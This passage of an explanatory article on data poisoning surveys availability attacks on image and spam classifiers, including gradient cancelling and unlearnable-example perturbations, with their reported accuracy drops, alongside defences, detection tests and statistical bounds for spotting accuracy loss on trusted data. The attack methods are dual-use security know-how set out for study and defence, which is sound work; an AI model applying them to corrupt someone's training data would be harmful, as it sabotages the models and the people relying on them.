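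−*t*/(1 + e<sup>*t*</sup>)

For an example that the model gets wrong, *t* is negative and this number is positive, without any upper limit. For an example that the model gets right, the number is negative, but it never goes below −0.278, which it reaches at *t* = 1.28. Beyond that point, the model already fits the example so well that its gradient fades. If the clean data average a positive number *c*, the poison must bring the total back to zero, and it can contribute at most 0.278 for each unit of budget. The attacker therefore needs

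ε ≥ *c*/0.278

or about 3.6 times *c*. Below this threshold, no poison can produce the model exactly, however extreme its features. Above it, suitable poison exists if the attacker can choose the features freely.

Lu and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The clean data are two spam messages, with feature values of 1 and −1, and one legitimate message, with a value of 0. The feature is useless here, so the trained model gives every message a two-thirds probability of being spam. Suppose an attacker wants to raise that probability to four-fifths. The score for "spam" is then 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. Each spam message contributes −1.386/5, or −0.277, and the legitimate message contributes 1.386/1.25, or 1.109. The average is 0.185, and dividing by 0.278 gives a threshold of about 0.66 poisoned messages per clean one. With three clean messages, the attacker therefore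 needs two poisoned ones, and no single poisoned message would be enough. Two extra spam messages with a feature value of 0 are enough, because four of the five messages are then spam.

Least-squares regression, which predicts a number and minimises the squared difference from the true value, has no such threshold. An example's gradient grows with its error, so an attacker with a smaller budget can compensate by using more extreme values. Suppose a model predicts the same number for every case, and its 100 clean training values average 0. Adding one value of 1,010 raises the average, and so the prediction, to 10. In principle, an attacker with any budget above zero can produce any model, but a defender can limit the damage by restricting the permitted values.

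The threshold is the amount of poison needed to reach one exact set of parameters, and it does not limit how far accuracy can drop. In the example with three messages, the poison changes the model's confidence but not its labels, since both models label every message as spam. Halving all the parameters of a logistic regression model also leaves its labels unchanged, but makes it less confident, which lowers the threshold. An attacker can therefore often find an equally inaccurate model that takes less poison to reach. Even an amount of poison below the threshold may bring training close enough to a bad model to do serious harm.

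### Accuracy drops from gradient cancelling

Lu and colleagues turned the equation into an attack called gradient cancelling. The attacker first makes a bad model by directly altering a trained model's parameters, then copies clean images and adjusts their pixels, but not their labels, until the gradients of the clean and poisoned images nearly cancel at the bad model's parameters. Because the bad model stays fixed, the attacker does not have to simulate retraining after every change, unlike in the Stackelberg attack. The researchers then trained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together and measured its accuracy.

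| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Drop of the bad model | Threshold | Drop at 3% | Drop at 10% | Drop at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 points | 115% | 22.97 points | 63.83 points | 67.01 points |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 20.03 points | 248% | 6.10 points | 9.77 points | 12.05 points |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 points | 98% | 9.55 points | 20.10 points | 23.80 points |
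| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 points | 129% | 13.73 points | 16.40 points | 18.33 points |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 points | 108% | 13.22 points | 16.11 points | 20.15 points |

TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training photographs. With 3% poison, the drops are several times those of the Stackelberg attack, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 5.54 points. The low damage in the earlier experiments on neural networks was therefore partly due to weak attacks. Although 3% is far below ResNet-18's threshold, its accuracy still fell more than half as far as that of the bad model the attacker was aiming for. The threshold is also less exact for neural networks. An attack needs at least that much poison to succeed, but even more poison does not guarantee that it can.

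The MNIST figures also depend on allowing poisoned pixels to take values outside the range found in clean images. With pixels restricted to that range, the drops at 3% were about half as large, at 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional network. A defence called Sever, which removes training examples with unusual gradients, reduced them further, to 9.66, 2.26 and 4.36 points. The attacker in all these tests knew the clean training data and the type of model, which Lu and colleagues admit may not be realistic. A less informed attacker who has to submit valid images would probably do less damage than the table shows.

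### An upper limit on the damage

Testing attacks can show that a dataset is vulnerable but not that it is safe, since a better attack may appear later. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack could do when the defender, before training, deletes examples that lie too far from the average of their class. The attacker knows this rule and submits only poison that will pass it.

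The calculation starts from the fact that the loss is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data cannot exceed its loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Training minimises that combined loss. Any other model of the same type therefore provides a limit, provided the calculation assumes the worst poison for that model. The lowest such limit is

minimum over *w* of [clean loss of *w* + ε × highest loss of *w* on any permitted example]

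where the clean loss is an average over the clean training data. To find this minimum, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that example. The examples it collects along the way also form an actual attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is close to the truth.

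The one-feature spam filter shows why the result depends on the data. Suppose the classes are centred on −3 and +3, and the defender removes anything more than 3 units from its class average. The worst poison that survives sits at the decision boundary, where its hinge loss is 1. With 3% poison, the total loss is 0.0085 from the clean data plus 0.03 from the poison. Every misclassified message has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can be no higher than about 3.9%. If the classes are centred on −1 and +1 instead, the same removal rule lets through poison with a loss of 3, and the clean loss is already 0.40. The limit is then 49%, which is too high to be very reassuring.

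Steinhardt and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. They assumed an ideal filter built from the true class averages. Even with 30% poison, they certified that an SVM's error would stay below 7% on the digits 1 and 7 and below 10% on Dogfish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4% on either dataset. But on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the ideal filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the label, which gives an attacker many ways to build a harmful review that passes the filter.

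These certificates are approximate. They require a convex loss, which excludes neural networks. They also assume that the training and test data are similar and that the filter removes little important clean data. Calculating them requires the clean data itself, so they are more useful for comparing defences in advance than for certifying a model whose training data may already be poisoned.

A real defender also has to estimate the class averages from data that may be poisoned. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the digits and Dogfish as resistant. With 30%, the attacker could shift the averages enough to get much more extreme examples past the filter, and the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on Dogfish. In later tests by Suya and colleagues on Enron, the same type of filter left considerably less room for extreme poison, but 3% poison still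 raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filter. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that 3% poison can get past a range of common outlier filters and raise the error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

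## Attacks that alter most or all of the training data

An attacker who controls every training image can make changes too small to look odd and still lower a neural network's accuracy on normal images to the level of guessing. Researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples, because a network trained on them learns almost nothing that helps with normal ones.

The owner of a dataset can alter all of it, which few outsiders could do. *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a social media company that publicly displays its users' photos, trains its own models on them, and wants to keep competitors from copying them to train equally good models. Individuals may want similar protection. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that one private company collected more than three billion face images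 without consent. In these cases the "attacker" is protecting data from a "victim" who uses it without permission, but a malicious data supplier could use the same methods.

The changes have to be hard to see, since people still want to look at the photos. The usual limit is 8/255, meaning each colour value of a pixel may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The labels stay correct, so these are clean-label attacks.

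### Error-minimising noise

As a network's loss on an example approaches zero, so does the gradient, and the example stops changing the parameters. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used this to protect images. They add noise that makes each training image very easy to classify, so that the network has nothing left to correct. With δ for the noise and *T* + δ for the altered training set, the attacker solves

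minimise over δ and *w*: *L*(*T* + δ, *w*)

The attacker and the victim both want the same loss to be low, unlike in the earlier two-level problem, so the attacker can alternate between training a network on the noisy images for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower the loss further. The attacker repeats this until the network makes almost no errors.

The noise can be a separate pattern for each image or one pattern shared by a whole class. Either kind reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 95% to below 20%. Noise that Huang and colleagues prepared with ResNet-18 also lowered the accuracy of three other networks. Random noise was much less effective, and when each image had its own random pattern, the network learned normally.

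### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a trained model misclassify it. Attackers normally use such examples for evasion, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) used them as training data. The researchers trained a network on clean images, froze it, and altered every image in 250 small steps to increase the frozen network's loss. They kept the original, correct labels and trained a new network on the altered images. The new network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

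Huang and colleagues had tried the same idea with 20 steps, but the network still learned. The group's own earlier method adjusted images so that their gradients would push a network towards worse performance on clean data. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 93% to 37% when the group knew the victim's training procedure, and to 55% when they did not.

In a targeted version, the attacker pushes all images of one class towards the same wrong class, for instance all dogs towards "cat". This version was much more effective than the untargeted attack on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Fowl and colleagues suggest that because the untargeted attack pushed images towards a fairly small number of classes, its changes were less useful for telling classes apart, so the new network could ignore them.

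| Perturbation of every training image | Dataset | Clean-test accuracy before | Clean-test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | CIFAR-10 | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.50% | 3.95% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 6.25% |
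| Adversarial, targeted | CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 7.25% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | ImageNet | 66.56% | 36.63% |
| Adversarial, targeted | ImageNet | 66.56% | 1.45% |

All the results in the table are for ResNet-18 with the 8/255 limit. Random noise of the same size lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 90.52%.

The targeted attack also helps explain why accuracy can fall below chance. A dog image pushed towards "cat" contains faint features that networks associate with cats, but its label is "dog". The new network learns that these features mean "dog", so it later labels clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the new network confused the pairs of classes that the attacker had chosen. They also trained a network on the altered images using the frozen network's wrong labels, so that a dog pushed towards "cat" was labelled "cat". Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

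### The shortcut account

Error-minimising noise makes images easier for a network to classify and adversarial perturbations make them harder, yet both ruin training. To find what the two have in common, Yu and colleagues gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained simple models to classify the perturbations alone. A linear model fitted 91.5% of the untargeted adversarial perturbations and 100% of the four other kinds tested. The same type of model reached only 49.9% on clean images. The perturbations were therefore almost linearly separable, meaning that weighted sums of pixel values are enough to tell the classes apart.

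Yu and colleagues concluded that the perturbations act as shortcuts. Networks can learn easy cues that happen to go with a label, such as the grass around cows, and then fail when the cue is missing. An unlearnable example contains such a cue, added on purpose. Learning what a dog looks like takes many layers and many examples, but the faint pattern added to images labelled "dog" is much simpler and predicts the label on every training image.

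Separability might have been a side effect, so they also tested whether it was enough on its own to lower test accuracy. They drew random points that clustered by class, turned them into faint image patterns and added these to the training images. The patterns worked as well as the optimised ones, and making them for ImageNet took seconds, whereas the optimised ones took dozens of hours.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, built an attack on this idea. It uses only a linear model to design perturbations that should reveal the label by themselves, while the rest of the image should give that model as little information as possible. The perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds to prepare and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. When they moved perturbations from training images onto randomly chosen clean test images, the network predicted the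 perturbation's label 96% of the time, whatever the image showed.

The account fits some attacks less well than others. The same test gave only 18% on a variant of error-minimising noise designed to resist a common defence, although that variant also ruins training. Its perturbations may depend more on the images they were made for.

### High accuracy on held-out data, low accuracy on clean data

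Suppose a firm downloads a dataset in which every image is perturbed. As is normal practice, it trains a network on most of the images and sets the rest aside as a held-out split. The held-out images contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so the network classifies them almost perfectly. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured the difference on CIFAR-10 in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*.

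| Perturbation | Accuracy on perturbed held-out images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern per class | 100.00% | 10.46% |
| 16 faint coloured blocks, one pattern per class | 100.00% | 15.27% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 99.99% | 10.02% |

Two other methods gave similar results, with 99.98% accuracy on the perturbed images and 10–14% on clean ones. Fowl and colleagues found the same gap between perturbed images and their clean originals. Their ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed images it was trained on, but only 6.16% of the originals.

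Held-out data can reveal that a network has memorised its training examples, but it does not expose these attacks, because the network has learned a rule that also holds for new images from the same source. Larger or repeated random splits would not help, nor would new photos from the same website if the owner perturbs every photo published there. The firm needs a trusted set of correctly labelled data that represents the real task and that the attacker could neither alter nor tailor the poison to. A small set would be enough to expose these attacks, because a normal network would classify about 19 of 20 clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and a poisoned one about two.

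The held-out score of 99.99% may itself be a warning sign, since ResNet-18 normally reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10. But a firm would notice this only if it already knew how hard the task was, and on an easier task it would take nearly perfect accuracy as a success.

### Stopping at the best moment

A trusted set can also limit the damage. Networks often learn something about the real content of the images before they come to rely on the shortcut, so their accuracy on clean images rises at first and then collapses. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and compared the highest clean-test accuracy during training with the final one.

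| Perturbation | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Adversarial, 100 steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per image | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Random pattern per class | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Four faint coloured blocks, one pattern per class | 24.51% | 11.45% |

The attack that lowered final test accuracy the most was seven times less effective against a defender who stopped training after eight epochs. When an attack made training loss fall quickly, test accuracy generally reached a lower peak, since the network had less time to learn anything else before it learned the poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore recommend judging attacks by peak test accuracy. They call early stopping a passive defence because many developers already use it without suspecting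 an attack.

Early stopping does not work with a perturbed held-out split, because accuracy on that split would keep rising as the network learned the shortcut, and the developer would keep one of the worst versions. Early stopping also does not repair the model. Even the best result in the table is nearly 30 percentage points below normal accuracy, so a defender with clean data would see that something was wrong.

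### Recognising a perturbed dataset without clean images

The shortcuts' simplicity also makes them detectable. Zhu and colleagues proposed two tests that need only the suspicious dataset. In the first, the defender trains a linear model or a small two-layer network on it. Models this simple cannot fit normal photographs well, so the dataset is probably perturbed if training accuracy exceeds the chosen threshold of 70%. On clean CIFAR-10, the linear model reached 46.53% training accuracy and the two-layer network 57.33%. On perturbed versions, the two-layer network reached at least 97.52%.

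In the second test, the defender brightens or darkens every training image by half the full range of pixel values, trains an ordinary deep network on the shifted images, and measures its accuracy on held-out images without the shift. The shift destroys most of what a network could learn from normal photographs, but the faint added patterns survive it. With darkened training images, accuracy was 49.08% for clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97.85% for the perturbed versions.

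Zhu and colleagues applied six perturbation methods to each of three datasets, producing 18 perturbed datasets. The two-layer network and the darkening test detected all 18, the brightening test 17 and the linear model 15. None of the tests flagged any of the three clean datasets. In a larger comparison that included more attacks, the two-layer network and the darkening test each missed one.

Three clean datasets are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, and the 70% threshold would not suit every task. A linear model gets 92% on clean MNIST digits, so the first test would wrongly flag them as poisoned. A defender has to know roughly how well a simple model should do on clean data for the task. The tests also apply to a dataset as a whole and do not identify individual perturbed images. They are less sensitive when only some images are perturbed. With 60% of the images perturbed, the darkening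 test still detected all five methods tried, but with 40% it detected only two, both by a narrow margin.

### When some of the images are clean

Most of these attacks fail if the victim has a modest amount of clean data. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with a separate pattern for each image. A model trained on all the images reached 86.85% accuracy, while one trained on only the clean 20% reached 84.30%. When they perturbed 40% of the images, accuracy was 93.10%, less than two points below normal.

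Fowl and colleagues found much the same for adversarial perturbations. When 20% of the data was clean, a network trained on the mixture reached 88.23% test accuracy, against 87.90% for one trained on the clean part alone. When 50% was clean, the mixture did slightly worse, at 92.20% against 92.48%. The perturbed images added almost nothing to accuracy, but they did little harm to what the network learned from the clean ones. A shortcut does not help with images that lack it, so the network still has to learn what clean images look like.

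Liu and colleagues give a mathematical version of this explanation. Let α be the perturbed share of the training set, *g*(*C*) the average gradient on the clean images and *g*(*U*) the average gradient on the perturbed ones. One training step of size η changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

−η *g*(*C*) · [α*g*(*U*) + (1 − α)*g*(*C*)]

They assume that the two gradients are at right angles, which their measurements support, so *g*(*C*) · *g*(*U*) is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)|*g*(*C*)|². The perturbed images then affect the change only by taking up a share α of each step. Gradient cancelling, whose poison opposes the clean gradient, did lasting damage with much less poison, but it could change images far more visibly.

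The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret when only part of the data is perturbed. A model trained on data that is 80% perturbed scores about eight points lower than one trained on fully clean data, but no worse than one trained on the clean 20% alone. Recovering the eight points would therefore require more clean images, because removing the perturbed ones would not raise accuracy.

Perturbing all the images of one class mainly lowers accuracy on that class. When Huang and colleagues did this to the birds in CIFAR-10, the network misclassified most clean birds but handled the other nine classes normally. In a face recognition test, they perturbed the photos of 50 people among 10,575. The network recognised 16% of the clean photos of those 50, compared with 86% for everyone else. If everyone had the same number of photos, overall accuracy would fall by only about a third of a percentage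 point. This helps someone who wants to avoid being recognised, but it is not an availability attack in the usual sense.

The 2025 version of *Beyond Full Poisoning* presents an attack designed for training sets that mix clean and perturbed images. The attacker first trains a bad network by giving wrong labels to the images they control. They then adjust the perturbations so that a network trained on the mixture, with correct labels, moves towards the bad one at each step. The attacker can do this without the victim's clean images by using similar ones. With 40% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy fell from 94% to 72.0%. With 80% perturbed, it fell to 60.2%, while seven older methods left it at 86% or more.

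This attack needs changes of up to 25/255, larger than the usual 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy was still 90.9% when 80% of the data was perturbed. If the images come from several sources, a defender can also look for the perturbed source by training a separate model on each one and testing them all on clean images. The model trained on the perturbed source does very badly, and this check identified the source every time.

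### Newer defences, pretrained models and the attacks built in reply

A defender who suspects a shortcut can try to destroy it before training. The oldest general method is adversarial training, which keeps altering the training images in whatever small way most confuses the network, so that it cannot rely on faint patterns. This raised accuracy to 83.01% against the targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues. But adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data, where the accuracy of one ImageNet network fell from 76.13% to 47.91%.

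*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise designed to withstand adversarial training. The attacker minimises the loss after the defender has made the alteration that raises it most, which adds a third level to the optimisation. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, adversarial training with alterations of up to 4/255 gave 46.01% test accuracy against this noise, compared with 69.92% against ordinary error-minimising noise. At 6/255, both gave about 77%.

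Ordinary image processing can work just as well. Liu and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale raised test accuracy after training on data with error-minimising noise from 24.82% to 89.15%, the same level as for clean greyscale images. Greyscale did not help against targeted adversarial perturbations, but heavy JPEG compression brought accuracy back to 83.14%. Their own perturbations resisted both methods better, although the heaviest compression still brought accuracy back to 76.71%. They acknowledge that a model will always have some way to relearn from such images, because the visible content is still there.

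Different perturbations need different treatment, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) automates the choice. The method trains a network on the perturbed data until it relies on the shortcut, then searches among up to 18 image operations for combinations that increase the network's loss the most without changing the picture too much. Training on images processed this way gave 80.0% accuracy on data with error-minimising noise, compared with 77.29% for randomly chosen operations. Random choice did better on two kinds of perturbation that had not been used in the search.

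Many developers avoid much of the problem without trying, because they start from a network already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, further trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10. With error-minimising noise, it reached 61.82% test accuracy, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch. With another method, it reached 82.72%, compared with 10.67% from scratch and close to the 84.10% it reached on clean data. When they replaced the pretrained layers one by one with untrained ones, the resistance gradually disappeared. A pretrained network already has features that connect the content of an image to its label, so the shortcut is no longer so much easier to learn.

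Pretrained networks varied in their resistance. One existing attack reduced the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 to 23.17%, but a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, kept 71.42% against it. Li and colleagues then built an attack specifically for pretrained networks. They repeatedly train a pretrained network on perturbed images with their true labels, then adjust the perturbations so that the pattern for "cat", placed on an image of a dog, makes the network answer "cat". The pattern therefore has to override the content of the image, whereas in older methods it only had to be an easier cue. The new attack reduced accuracy to 14.40% on ResNet-18 and 14.82% on ResNet-50. Accuracy stayed below 28% under all but the heaviest JPEG compression, which raised it to 68.08%.

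These experiments perturbed every training image, so they don't show how well the attack would work against a victim who also has clean images. The pretrained network's clean accuracy was 84.10%, about ten points below what ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch. A better-tuned pretrained network might behave differently.

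## Why accuracy on trusted data reveals the attack

Availability attacks are "usually detectable by monitoring the standard performance metrics of ML models", according to Vassilev and colleagues. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, write from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that testing can expose an attack on availability because the model's accuracy falls. The argument has four premises:

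1. The attack succeeds only by lowering accuracy on the real task.
2. Accuracy on a trusted set is a good estimate of accuracy on the real task.
3. The defender knows roughly what accuracy to expect without poison.
4. The defender can trace a shortfall to poison in time for this to matter.

The premise that the harm shows in accuracy holds almost by definition for availability attacks, but not for backdoors or attacks on small groups of inputs. Whether a defender can trace a drop in accuracy early enough is a practical matter. Vassilev and colleagues caution that finding an attack during testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing it during training, as many defences try to do. The other two premises are statistical. A trusted set gives a reliable estimate of accuracy under fairly weak conditions, but knowing what accuracy to expect is often harder.

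### A bound that holds for any training data

Suppose a defender has a finished filter and *n* trusted messages, drawn independently from the mail that the filter will face. Let *R* be the filter's true error rate and *R̂* the share of the trusted messages that it gets wrong. *R̂* could be low by luck even though *R* is high. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of this. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) derives it in three steps.

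For any positive number λ, the gap *R* − *R̂* is at least *t* exactly when e<sup>λ(*R* − *R̂*)</sup> is at least e<sup>λ*t*</sup>. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, so the chance of a gap of *t* or more is at most the average of e<sup>λ(*R* − *R̂*)</sup> divided by e<sup>λ*t*</sup>.

Each message contributes either 0 (correct) or 1 (wrong) to the error count. Because the messages are independent, the average of e<sup>λ(*R* − *R̂*)</sup> is a product of *n* factors, one per message. Each contribution is between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma each factor is at most e<sup>λ²/(8*n*²)</sup>. The product is therefore at most e<sup>λ²/(8*n*)</sup>.

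The bound is now e<sup>λ²/(8*n*) − λ*t*</sup>, and it is smallest at λ = 4*nt*, which gives

probability that *R* − *R̂* ≥ *t* is at most e<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *t* gives a one-sided 95% margin of √(ln 20/(2*n*)). The margin is 12.2 percentage points with 100 trusted examples, 2.7 with 2,000 and 1.2 with 10,000. The same margin applies to a good model that looks bad by chance.

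The proof holds however the filter was produced. It applies whether the attacker controlled 1% of the training data or all of it, and whether the attack used flipped labels, dictionary emails or a method that nobody has published yet. If poisoning has cut a filter's true accuracy to 85%, the chance that it scores 94% or more on 2,000 trusted messages is less than one in 100 trillion.

The proof requires the model to be fixed independently of the trusted examples. The inequality fails for a model scored on its own training data, but holds when the training set is separate and independent, as the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains. It also does not protect the firm that tested on a held-out split full of perturbed images, because those images did not come from the real task. Whether a given set is clean and representative is a separate, large question.

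Developers can unknowingly weaken the trusted set's independence by using it to choose between models. If a defender uses it to pick the best of 100 snapshots from one training run, the winning score may be high partly by chance. The defender can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% probability of failure among the snapshots, so that the bound holds for all of them at once. With 2,000 examples, this widens the margin from 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points. The guarantee is still useful because the margin grows very slowly with the number of snapshots, but it does not cover a team that keeps redesigning its model in response to the scores.

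Hoeffding's margin is also usually wider than necessary, because it allows for a model that is right half the time, when measured accuracy varies most by chance. Gorriz gives a tighter version that accounts for how much the errors vary. For a model that is about 90% accurate on 2,000 examples, it reduces the margin from 2.7 percentage points to about 1.7.

The bound limits how far an attacker can lower average accuracy without being detected. Suppose a clean model would have been 95% accurate, and the defender measures 94% on 10,000 trusted examples. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy is at least 92.8%, so the attack has lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points. A 2.2-point drop could still do a lot of harm in total, since it would mean 22,000 extra mistakes in a million messages, and those mistakes may all affect the same few people.

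Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and then tests it on data the company has never seen. They note that indiscriminate attacks would fail this test, so research on malicious trainers has focused on attacks that keep accuracy high, such as backdoors.

### What accuracy to expect

A score of 88% is alarming if the clean baseline is 95%, but reassuring if the baseline is also 88%. The defender has to estimate this baseline because they cannot train the same model on the same data without the poison.

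An earlier version of the model is the obvious baseline, but comparing against it can hide an attack. Last month's spam filter may have scored 96% on last month's mail, while the new one scores 94% on this month's. The drop might come from poison, or from spam that has become harder to recognise. The defender can score both filters on this month's trusted mail to separate these causes, but the old filter is now out of date. If it scores 93%, the new filter looks like an improvement, even if a clean one would have reached 96%.

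An earlier model may also contain poison. If an attacker lowers the accuracy of a regularly retrained mail filter by half a point each week, the filter will have lost five points after ten weeks, but a defender who compares each version only with the previous one will see only half-point drops. Keeping an old, well-tested version as a fixed reference helps, although it becomes less relevant as the mail changes.

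A model trained on trusted data alone is another possible baseline. The attacker cannot have lowered its accuracy, but it has had far fewer examples to learn from, so its score is usually too low to serve as the clean baseline. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how much the number of training examples matters for Laya, a model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They trained Laya on up to 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model, and tested it on 1,065 others. They also replaced some training labels with wrong ones but left the test labels unchanged.

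| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 143 examples | 74.3% |
| 564 examples | 79.8% |
| 1,413 examples | 84.8% |
| 2,818 examples | 86.9% |
| 2,818 examples, 20% with a random wrong label | about 83.5% |
| 2,818 examples, 20% with the most easily confused wrong label | about 79.5% |

Suppose a defender trusts 564 of these examples and knows nothing about the rest. A model trained on only the trusted examples scores 79.8%. If an attacker has given a fifth of the full set the most confusing wrong labels, a model trained on the full set scores about the same, so the defender sees no shortfall even though the poison has lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points.

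A defender could train on increasing amounts of trusted data and extend the accuracy curve to the size of the full dataset, but Khan and Misri's results suggest that extending such curves very far is unreliable. The curve that best fitted their results levelled off at 99.9%, even though a second language model agreed with only about 97% of the test labels. Curves that they forced to level off at 94%, 96% or 98% fitted almost as well. Any trusted examples that the defender uses for training are also no longer available for an independent test. Cross-validation addresses this by training several models, each on most of the data, and testing each on the rest. But the training sets overlap, so the scores are not independent, and Gorriz warns against treating them as if they were.

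Results on similar tasks are the easiest baseline to find and probably the least reliable. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, linear SVMs trained on clean data made more than ten times as many errors telling 4 from 9 as telling 6 from 9, though all the digits came from the same dataset. Published results for the same task can also mislead. Lu and colleagues trained logistic regression on all 60,000 MNIST training images and reached 92.35% accuracy, while a 2026 study that used 8,000 reached 90.05%. A defender who used the first figure as the baseline for the second model would see a 2.3-point shortfall even if no data had been poisoned.

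Some defenders don't need to estimate the clean baseline. If a filter is useless below 90% accuracy, the defender can reject any filter that scores lower, whatever the cause. This rule catches the most destructive attacks, but it misses an attack that reduces accuracy from 97% to 92%.

### How many examples it takes to see a small drop

Even with the right baseline, a defender needs enough trusted examples to tell a real drop in accuracy from chance. Suppose the clean baseline is exactly 90%. The defender uses a one-sided 5% test, raising an alarm if the score is so low that a clean model would do that badly only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power at a true accuracy of 89%, meaning an 80% chance of raising the alarm if accuracy has fallen to that level.

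The standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a model with true accuracy *p*. The alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors below the baseline, and the poisoned model's true accuracy another 0.84 standard errors below the threshold. With a baseline of *p*₀ and a poisoned accuracy of *p*₁, the number of examples is

*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))/(*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

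For a fall from 90% to 89%, this gives about 5,700 examples. If the defender has to estimate the baseline by testing a clean model on a separate sample, chance affects both scores, and the defender needs about 11,600 examples for each model.

| Drop from 90% | Examples, baseline known exactly | Examples per model, two separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 22,600 | 45,500 |
| 1 point | 5,700 | 11,600 |
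| 2 points | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 5 points | 250 | 540 |
| 10 points | 70 | 155 |

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, so large drops need very few. The gradient-cancelling attack that took nearly 14 points off ResNet-18's accuracy would usually be visible with 50 trusted images. Small drops are easier to detect when the clean model rarely makes mistakes. If the baseline accuracy is known, about 600 images would be enough to detect the 1.11-point drop that the Stackelberg attack caused in a convolutional network on MNIST.

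These figures assume independent examples. Two thousand messages from 20 senders contain much less information than 2,000 messages from different people, since a filter that misjudges one newsletter probably misjudges the whole series. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a test for language models with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two models ranked next to each other differed by 6.6 points, a difference that 432 independent questions would be enough to establish. But most of the gap came from particular subjects. After correcting for this, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 questions were needed, more than the test contains.

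### Comparing two models on the same examples

A defender who has a reference model can reduce these numbers by scoring both models on the same trusted examples. Some messages are hard for any filter, and a shared sample that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores. With separate samples, one model may be scored on more of the hard messages and look worse for that reason alone.

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a difference in accuracy between two models on the same examples is real. It uses only the examples that exactly one of the models gets right. Suppose a reference filter and a new filter both label the same 2,000 messages. The reference filter alone is right on 50, and the new filter alone is right on 30, so the new filter's accuracy is one point lower. If the filters were equally good, which one was right on each of these 80 messages would be like a coin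 toss, and the reference filter would be right on 50 or more about 2% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real. With two separate samples of 2,000 messages and accuracies of about 90%, a drop of one point or more would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

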